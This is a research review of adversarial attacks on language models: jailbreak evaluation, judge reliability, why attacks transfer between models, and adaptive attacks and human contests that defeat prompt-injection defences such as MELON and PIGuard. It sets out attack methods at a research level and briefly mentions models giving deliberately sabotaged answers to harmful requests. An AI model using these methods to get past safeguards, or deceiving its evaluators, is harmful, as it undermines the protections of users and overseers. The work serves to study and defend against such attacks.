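Researchers who moved to language models could study more realistic attackers, but they lost their old way of measuring progress. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress. In 2026 Rando and colleagues published the paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under the blunter title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They write in the new abstract that the work "may be failing" already.

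Their main contrast is between two kinds of safety property. A robust image classifier *f* should satisfy this condition for a picture *x* with the correct label *y*:

*f*(*x* + *d*) = *y*, for every change *d* within the bound

The right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the label *y* should change too, and a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. The bound is a crude substitute for having a person look at every altered picture and decide what it now shows.

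For a jailbreak, the condition is different:

*f*(*p*) is not in *H*, for every prompt *p*

Here *H* is the set of harmful answers. It is the same for every prompt, so Rando and colleagues call the property input-independent. Limiting the attacker's changes would therefore serve no purpose.

The hard part now is defining *H*. Any researcher can copy a bound of 8/255, but "harmful" has no formal definition. The condition also counts cases where a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, even though the output gives the user nothing new.

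Developers also cannot always judge an answer without its context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of laboratory protocols that are useful for both harmless and harmful biology. It also notes that people can split some harmful tasks into individually harmless steps. No single answer would then belong in *H*, even though the answers together would give the user everything they wanted.

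Prompt injection doesn't fit the input-independent pattern. An agent should email a file if the user asked for it but not if a web page did, so the right action depends on the input, as it does for a classifier. But an attack's success is easier to verify, because a program can check whether the agent sent the file. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of an injection is often clear, but they still count injection among the harder problems because the attacker can write anything and a good test needs a realistic agent with working tools.

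### What becomes harder without a bound

Gradient attacks found worst-case inputs for image classifiers better than people could, so adversarial training could use strong attacks. But people still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do, and developers mostly train against attacks they already know.

A bound on the size of a change also made proofs possible. Certified defences for images guarantee that no change within the bound will alter the label. Nobody can write an equivalent guarantee that no prompt will cause harm. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general task as finding the worst-case risk over all admissible attacks, but someone must first decide which attacks are admissible and what counts as a risk.

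Studies are also harder to compare. RobustBench can test every image network with the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, but *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) notes that no equivalent exists for jailbreaks. Companies update their models without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

### Scoring by another model

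A large study produces too many answers for people to read, so researchers rely on automatic judges. Robey compared six of them with three human experts, who agreed with one another 95% of the time. A rule that searched for typical refusal words misclassified 23% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. A small trained classifier missed 74% of the real jailbreaks.

Larger judges also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested several on 596 human-labelled answers. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. The same attack could therefore appear to fail or succeed depending on the judge.

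*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the output of actual attacks. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, passed the answers to a first judge, and had people label 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. They then gave four other judges equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from this set. The judges did little better than chance. On answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one judge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where guessing would give 0.5. This test was harder than normal use because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. The result applies to doubtful answers, which often determine whether a study reports a success.

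Such errors favour attacks that make many attempts. One method, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless answers is 63%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the methods before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them made the same mistake.

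A judge can also make one model look safer than another when they are equally safe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the effect with a formula. If *a* is the true success rate of an attack, the reported rate will on average be:

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × *a* + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − *a*)

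In their example, an attack actually succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the reported success rate is 46% on the first system and 60% on the second, because the judge makes different errors on each. It catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones on the first system, and it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

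Even with a perfect judge, success rates can be hard to compare, because some methods get more tries than others. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG. Their method sampled 392 answers per request under different settings and kept the most promising, while GCG got one. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a harmful request, the chance that it does so at least once in 392 tries is 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, they got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

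Some of the requests in that study weren't harmful, such as one asking how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did.

Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer counts as a successful attack. Testers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) were unsure whether a model fails as soon as it engages with a harmful request, or only when its answer is accurate enough to use. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors that make them harmless. Such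 an answer would count as a successful jailbreak if an attempt to comply is enough, but as a successful defence if the answer has to be usable.

Automatic judges can also distort tests of defences. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence uses the same judge as the evaluation and blocks every answer the judge flags. The defence would get a perfect score by definition, even if the judge missed most of the harm.

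### Is the new problem really worse?

One of the objections that Rando and colleagues discuss is very close to what Gilmer and colleagues had said. It holds that researchers could have invented a toy version of the jailbreak problem, for instance by limiting attackers to a prefix of fixed length, but chose to study realistic attackers. On this view, security was always this hard, and the field used to avoid the difficulty.

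This is a good argument for the change in attackers, but not for the loss of precision. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to state exactly what an attacker could do and to justify it with a real system. Jailbreak studies usually allow the attacker any prompt, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that these studies seldom define what counts as success.

Some chatbot outputs are forbidden whatever the input, which might also make the defender's job easier. A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must use the label "guacamole" for guacamole but not for a cat. A defender could therefore check the model's activations for signs of forbidden content and stop the answer. Rando and colleagues reply that attackers can ask for the same knowledge in harmless-looking pieces. They add that similar detectors for adversarial images failed against later attacks,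 and that researchers have already bypassed some of the new detectors. The case for easier defence is most convincing for outputs that are unacceptable in any context, and much weaker for information with legitimate uses.

Another objection is that a model doesn't have to be robust if the system around it catches most failures. Gilmer and colleagues had suggested something similar for classifiers. For example, a voice assistant can notify its owner of every command, and a phone can check the depth of a face as well as its picture. Rando and colleagues agree that added safeguards protect users, but object that companies often keep them secret, which prevents outsiders from testing them and has led to serious breaches in other areas of security.

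A defence can work without secrecy, though. CaMeL's design is public, and it guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to an agent's plan. That guarantee is as precise as any bound on pixel changes. At least for prompt injection, it contradicts the pessimistic claim that defences for language models can have no principled basis.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may generally be true, but they distinguish between typical attacks and the worst one. This distinction is sound, since attackers look for the worst case, and there they see little improvement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly describes developers' safeguards as useful but says users can still persistently get leading models to perform harmful tasks. But unreliable measurements could hide progress as easily as exaggerate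 it, so they can't support the claim in the ICML title that there has been none.

### Smaller problems with clear answers

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are studying a real security weakness or trying to understand adversarial attacks scientifically. They accept a vague definition of harm in work on real weaknesses if the danger is obvious. For scientific work, they want small, formally defined problems, such as attacks limited to bounded changes to an image's pixels. They argue that if researchers can't solve these, there is little hope of solving the larger ones.

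*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case and proposes such problems, including stopping a model from producing slurs and having it keep a key secret. A program can check the output for either without a judge. But an attacker could ask for the key in encoded form or one character at a time, so researchers would still have to decide which disguised answers count.

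*A Coin Flip for Safety* still uses the usual harmful requests, but selects the 41 that judges assess most reliably. The judges' average accuracy rises, but only to 70%. Selecting requests that are easy to judge may also exclude subtle or serious harms.

The main argument against studying small problems is the history of image research. Researchers spent years on bounded perturbations, which were easy to measure, but the resulting defences failed when Gilmer and colleagues changed the image background. Similarly, a model that never reveals a secret key might be just as easy to jailbreak in other ways. Small problems can show whether a method works at all, but researchers still have to test it against realistic attacks.

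Prompt injection may offer a better compromise. Researchers can clearly determine whether an agent sent a file to a stranger, and a real attacker would want that outcome. Iyer and colleagues' catalogue showed that research has been moving in this direction, but most tests still use simulated tools, and adding new tasks takes a lot of work.

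## Do attacks on images and on text share a mechanism?

If altered images, jailbreaks and injections exploit the same weakness, they should behave alike. The best-studied test is whether they transfer from one model to another. Researchers have known since 2013 that images altered to fool one classifier can fool others, and GCG's suffixes transferred from small open models to commercial chatbots. Whether this similarity suggests a common cause depends on why attacks transfer.

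### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave the best-known answer from image research in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. Such a pattern can be useful on ordinary pictures even though a small change to the picture reverses it.

They defined this for a problem with two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* assigns a number to each picture *x*, and *d* is any change within the attacker's bound:

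- Useful: the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero.
- Fragile: the average of the lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + *d*) is below zero.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether classifiers rely on features that are both useful and fragile. Each CIFAR-10 training picture was altered slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then given that class's label. A person might see a dog labelled "ship", for example. A new classifier trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

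In a harder version, the new label depended on the true one, so every dog might be labeled a ship, for example. Learning from the visible features would then lead to wrong answers, but the classifier still scored 43.7% on real pictures. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help to classify those pictures.

Models trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile patterns, which would explain why an attack built on one model can fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50, a common image network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks built on a ResNet-50.

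They accepted that adversarial examples can have other causes too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether the fragile patterns are as useful as ordinary features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how often attacks use these patterns. They trained four copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points, then checked whether pictures that fooled the original network also changed the copies' predictions.

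With a bound of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks barely affected the copies, compared with 0.2% at the usual 8/255. Attacks limited to very small changes often exploit a quirk of one network, but when larger changes are allowed, they mostly exploit features the networks share. Crawford and colleagues identified shared features by their effect on the copies, which is itself a form of transfer, so these percentages aren't an independent explanation of why attacks transfer.

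They also found that random crops, small rotations and similar changes returned about 86% of pictures to their correct label for attacks built specifically to leave the copies unaffected, but only 4.5% for ordinary attacks.

### Crowded representations

A rival explanation is that networks are vulnerable because of how they store features. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be perpendicular, so activating one also slightly activates others. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others. An attacker who raises each of those by 0.1 raises the first by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many overlapping features together, so the network usually works well.

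Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this on small artificial networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They had no way to control superposition directly in a real network, so in the image network ResNet18 they could test only the effect of adversarial training, which again seemed to reduce superposition.

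*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses superposition to explain why attacks transfer between networks. The researchers trained small networks on artificial data and attacked one network with inputs built to fool another. When the input features were unrelated, each network arranged them differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When correlations between the features forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, attacks transferred 98% of the time. When a network had enough dimensions to give each class its own perpendicular direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

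Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, though there may be other causes. On their account, a feature that is fragile in one network could be robust in another that stores it separately. Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation. Both explanations predict that attacks will transfer between models trained on similar data, so transfer alone isn't enough to identify the cause, even for images.

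### Image jailbreaks that failed to transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between vision-language models, which accept pictures and text and answer in text. Transfer might be expected, since altered pictures transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks transfer between language models. The researchers used more than 40 open models. They used gradients to build pictures that would make a model answer many different harmful requests, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and helpful the answers were.

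Each picture worked on the model it was built on but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Building one picture against several models at once is a common way to improve transfer. A picture built against eight models jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

The researchers found partial transfer only between nearly identical models. In one test, they made a picture to attack one model and tried it on three others that had started from the same weights and trained on the same data plus some extra. Those three models' harmfulness scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. In another test, a picture made using an early version of a model lost most of its effect on a version trained three times as long.

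Jointly attacking eight models closely related to the target usually worked almost as well as attacking the target itself, but it failed when the target had been through an extra training stage. Schaeffer and colleagues reported only that they had failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, and did not claim that none exist.

These results fit poorly with the view that jailbreaks are a new form of adversarial example. The researchers used the same kind of gradient attack that works on classifiers, but here it lacked one of its best-known properties.

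### Two networks related by a rotation

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the input can transfer between models because models trained on similar data respond to inputs in similar ways. But each model has its own internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on. An attack on these numbers should transfer only if the two models represent the same input with similar numbers.

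They showed this with two networks that always give the same output. The first converts an input *x* into a list of *H* numbers, *φ*(*x*), and combines them using weights *w*:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*)

The second network stores a rotated version of the list, *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*), where *Q* is a rotation. Its weights are *Q*ᵀ*w*, which is *w* turned in the same way, so the two rotations cancel out:

(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*)) = *w* · *φ*(*x*)

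Any change to *x* therefore affects both networks equally.

Now suppose the attacker adds a change *d* directly to the internal list. The first network's output moves by *w* · *d*, and the second's by (*Q*ᵀ*w*) · *d*, which equals *w* · (*Qd*). The strongest change of a given length against the first network points along *w*. The share of its effect that carries over to the second is:

*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) ÷ |*w*|² = cos *θ*

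Here *θ* is the angle between *w* and *Qw*. If the rotation turns *w* by 60 degrees, half the effect carries over. At 90 degrees none does, and beyond that the attack moves the output in the opposite direction.

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular. For a random rotation, *R* is therefore usually close to zero and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about:

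√(2 ÷ (π*H*))

The smallest LLaMA has a hidden dimension of 4,096, which gives √(2 ÷ 12,868) ≈ 0.012, so the transferred effect would average about 1.2% of the original. Quadrupling the number of dimensions only halves this average, but the chance of a strong effect falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that at least 10% of the effect carries over, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

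The derivation assumes that the networks compute the same function, which guarantees that input attacks transfer. It doesn't explain why separately trained models, which compute different functions, would fail on the same inputs. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

### Tests on trained models

To look for the same pattern in trained models, Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, differing only in their random seeds. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other copies as on the attacked ones, while changes to the internal activations fooled the attacked copies but mostly failed on the others. The main exceptions were at the first layer, possibly because the copies' representations had diverged least there.

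The language-model experiments used 80 optimised artificial embeddings, placed before each harmful request. These embeddings could jailbreak the model they were optimised on, though the results varied a lot between runs. They rarely affected other models with the same hidden dimension.

The researchers also tested text attacks on 16 vision-language models from the main collection Schaeffer and colleagues had used. They built GCG suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and was generally higher when a model shared its language model with the pair used to build the suffix. Sharing a vision encoder made little difference.

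A further experiment tested whether internal attacks transfer between models whose representations line up. It used 13 related models, made by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saving versions along the way. Artificial embeddings built on one version now worked consistently on others. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

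Some independent models scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, a second measure of similarity that ignores rotations. These models may therefore be close to the case in the derivation, where the representations are similar but point in different directions.

In the vision-language models, the mismatch appeared just after the adapter, where no two models represented pictures similarly. The adapter converts the vision encoder's output into embeddings for the language model. When Gupta and colleagues skipped it and optimised the embeddings directly against the language model, the attacks did transfer.

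This fits their explanation, but that explanation depends on how they classify image jailbreaks. Pixels are as much a shared input as text is, but Gupta and colleagues treat an image as an internal change because it reaches the language model through an adapter that differs between models. They adopted this classification after image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. They also tested only models with adapters, although another group had seen the same failure in Chameleon models, which combine images and text from the start.

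### Later results on image jailbreaks

Other researchers think the early attacks fitted one model too closely. *FORCE* (2025) found that image jailbreaks tend to rely on features specific to the attacked model and are very sensitive to small variations. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also blames overfitting, and reports that an image built on a single open model can transfer to unseen models.

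*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported image jailbreaks that work on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the method uses classifiers trained on the target models' responses, so it doesn't test transfer alone.

The result from Cui and colleagues is the more direct challenge to Gupta and colleagues. If adversarial images can transfer between models that nobody has aligned, passing through an adapter doesn't rule out transfer. What Crawford and colleagues found for classifiers may also apply here. Attacks that exploited one network's quirks were unstable and didn't transfer, much as *FORCE* describes early image jailbreaks, while attacks on shared features were more stable and did transfer. Image and text jailbreaks may therefore have differed partly because early searches for image jailbreaks found model-specific quirks first.

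### Why text jailbreaks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied how jailbreaks transfer between 20 open language models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, sampled ten answers from each model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts, and had another model score the answers. They compared results for all 380 pairs of source and target models.

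They measured the models' similarity using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, then calculated how much two models' lists overlapped. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted fairly well whether it would succeed on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

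To test whether similarity was a cause, the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They included the imitating model's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training, and used none of the other model's answers to such requests. For one of the three pairs tested, a Qwen model and a larger Gemma model, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated.

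Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to a causal test of similarity. But imitation changes both how a model answers and how it represents prompts, and the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. Angell and colleagues' measure also ignores rotations, so two models could score highly on it even if an attack on one's internal numbers had no effect on the other. Their results therefore fit the broader idea that similar models respond similarly to the same text, but don't confirm the geometric condition that Gupta and colleagues proposed.

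In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of language models. For each of four models, they used GCG to build 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful prompts, then tested each suffix on the other 99 prompts, giving 990,000 combinations per model. Prompts with similar meanings were only slightly more likely to share a successful suffix.

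How far the suffix pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction predicted success much better. A push one standard deviation larger was associated with about 3.6 times the odds of success on Llama 3.2 and 35 times on Llama 2. When the researchers considered several factors together, the push had the largest effect on three of the four models. On the fourth, Vicuna, how strongly the prompt had activated the refusal direction before they added the suffix mattered more.

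They also changed GCG's search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. The share of successful combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below the original level when the search favoured larger pushes too heavily. This is some evidence that the push contributes to success, although the gain was small.

Most of this analysis concerns transfer between prompts on one model. Between models, suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. The similarity of two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly safety-trained model, so the difference may come from how hard each model is to jailbreak. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions when comparing transfer with similarity, which would hide such a difference.

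### Separating the explanations

Transfer studies give some support to the view that neural networks share a general weakness, because models that have learned similar things tend to fail on similar inputs in both images and text. But none of the experiments showed that superposition or the fragile features found in photographs cause jailbreaks.

The suffix results fit the training explanation better, because safety training teaches a model to refuse and an image classifier has no refusals to suppress. Angell and colleagues argue that their imitation experiment shows a deeper flaw than a failure of safety training to generalise. But training could still explain their result, because a model that imitates another's harmless answers may also learn to follow instructions the way that other model does.

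Transfer is even weaker evidence about whether prompt injection is a flaw in system design. A planted command in plain English may work on many models simply because they all understand English and follow instructions. The Base64 attack on GPT-4 mostly failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't read the encoding well. Whether an attack transfers can therefore depend on which abilities the models share, regardless of the geometry of their representations.

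Finding that every jailbreak moves a model away from refusal wouldn't show that the attacks share a cause, because any successful jailbreak has to prevent a refusal, whether it uses altered pixels, a meaningless suffix or a role-play story. To test for a shared cause, researchers would need to change a suspected one and see which attacks become weaker.

Researchers could do this with several versions of one small vision-language model. Some would differ only in the width of a layer, which Stevinson and colleagues used to control superposition in image classifiers. Others would have the same width but different amounts of safety training. The researchers would build new attacks for every version, including pictures that the model misidentifies, image jailbreaks, optimised suffixes and hand-written role-play prompts. Wider layers may also make a model more capable, so the researchers would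 have to compare versions that perform similarly on ordinary inputs.

If superposition is the common weakness, reducing it should weaken all these attacks. If safety training is the main cause of jailbreaks, changing it should affect jailbreaks but leave image classification errors mostly unchanged. The results might also show that jailbreaks have different causes, with suffixes depending on superposition and role-play prompts on safety training.

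## Are defences against adaptive attackers improving?

Researchers often published defences that stopped the known attacks on image models, and other researchers then beat them with variants of those attacks. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial images. The field learned to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

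Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued in 2025 that people defending language models had neglected this lesson. Many tested their defences on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

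### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The 12 defences belong to four classes:

- Prompting: Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On fixed tests, attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search raised the figure above 95%. A third defence, RPO, adds wording meant to prevent harmful answers. Attacks on it succeeded 98% of the time.
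- Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded every time against the first two and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which had reported 2%.
- Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate classifier to look for attacks. PIGuard did best, and attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.
- Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about.

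The defence MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text and MELON raises an alarm. A search for injections, run without information about MELON, still succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. When the researchers added a description of how MELON works, the search targeted such injections and succeeded 95% of the time.

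Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and people. Each repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the best attempts to propose better ones. In the automated search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts after seeing how the target had responded, and another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times, but successful searches typically needed between 13 and 110 queries.

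The table gives results from AgentDojo. The attack columns show the share of test cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. The second column shows how many ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
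| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive search broke the same undefended model in three quarters of cases. A new defence tested on that model with only the fixed attack would therefore have received a perfect score whether or not it worked.

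GPT-5 Mini was also harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro with nearly any defence, so the choice of model often mattered more than the choice of defence. Nasr and colleagues think a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't run one. Its results are therefore the weakest support for their conclusion that none of the defences is robust.

The study also gave the attacker a lot of help. For instance, the search used each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. Security researchers usually assume a well-informed attacker, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once someone learns how it works. The study left out CaMeL and similar designs because they fix the plan in advance, which makes the attack impossible in most of the chosen cases.

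### People against automated attackers

In the same study, more than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections by hand, watched how the agent reacted and tried again. Contestants and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded on each combination, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

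In image research, by contrast, programs had been better attackers than people because they can follow the gradient through thousands of pixel values, which a person can't do by hand. People contributed by working out why an attack was failing and writing better code.

The gradient is a much poorer guide for text, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. An automated search may also get only a report that an attempt failed, with no measure of how close it came. But people understand the language the model was trained on, so they can guess why an agent ignored an instruction and give it a more believable reason to obey. Nasr and colleagues compare this to ordinary computer security, where attackers use tools but still devise most new attacks themselves.

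The contest compared one run of the search with hundreds of people, and counted the people as successful if any one of them succeeded, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search.

By July 2026 the order had reversed again, at least in one test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that the company trained to attack other models. The training used as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red practised against a group of models that were learning to defend themselves at the same time. It earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting while still finishing the user's task.

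OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of a public contest whose scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. The people were at a disadvantage because the contest added GPT-5.1 only for its final wave, and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts GPT-Red had. Even so, the gap is large, and it means that people missed a working attack in most of the scenarios where they failed.

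### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

That contest was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan ran with support from several AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reported that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks and succeeded 8,648 times.

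Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and let the attacker fill in one piece of text that the agent would read. To succeed, the attacker usually had to get the agent to take a specific harmful action and keep its final message to the user from revealing the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the message.

Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI generally did best. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 got similar scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more.

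When 2,679 of the successful attacks were rerun on every model, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An attacker who beats the strongest model therefore often has an attack that works on the others, while finding attacks on a weak model helps much less.

One family of attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording. This suggests that defences that depend on differences between models may fail, since one person's attack can work on models from several companies.

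### Why the success rates look so different

Most of the gap between "above 90%" in one study and "0.5% to 8.5%" in the other comes from differences in what each study counted, so the figures don't show that defences improved enormously in a few months.

In the automated tests, Nasr and colleagues counted a case as broken if the search found a working attack within its budget, however many attempts had failed first. The Arena's success rate covered every attempt, including those by beginners and early drafts of attacks that later worked. Participants could also test an attack before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

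Each study also gives figures in the unit the other uses. In the human contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the share of individual submissions that succeeded against a defended agent ranged from 0.0% to 43.7%, depending on the model, task and defence. Against MELON, the share never exceeded 2.4%, but people still produced 69 successful injections. In the Arena, people broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main waves, although only 8.5% of their attempts worked. They broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37.

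Other differences remain after correcting for the unit. Attacks in the Arena had to stay hidden, which made success harder, but contestants had an easier task in that they saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defences added to a model, whereas the Arena tested models on their own. So neither study's rate can be used to confirm or refute the other's.

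The Opus result is still the most encouraging one in either study. After about 12,000 attempts, 24 of the 37 scenarios had no successful attack. But each scenario received only about 320 attempts on average, and the GPT-Red test shows how much human contestants can miss, so it would be wrong to treat the 24 as secure.

### What a 0.5% success rate means

Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

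1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

At 8.5% per attempt, the same calculation gives more than 99.9%. A company's agents may read thousands of outside messages a day, so even the lower rate can be a serious risk.

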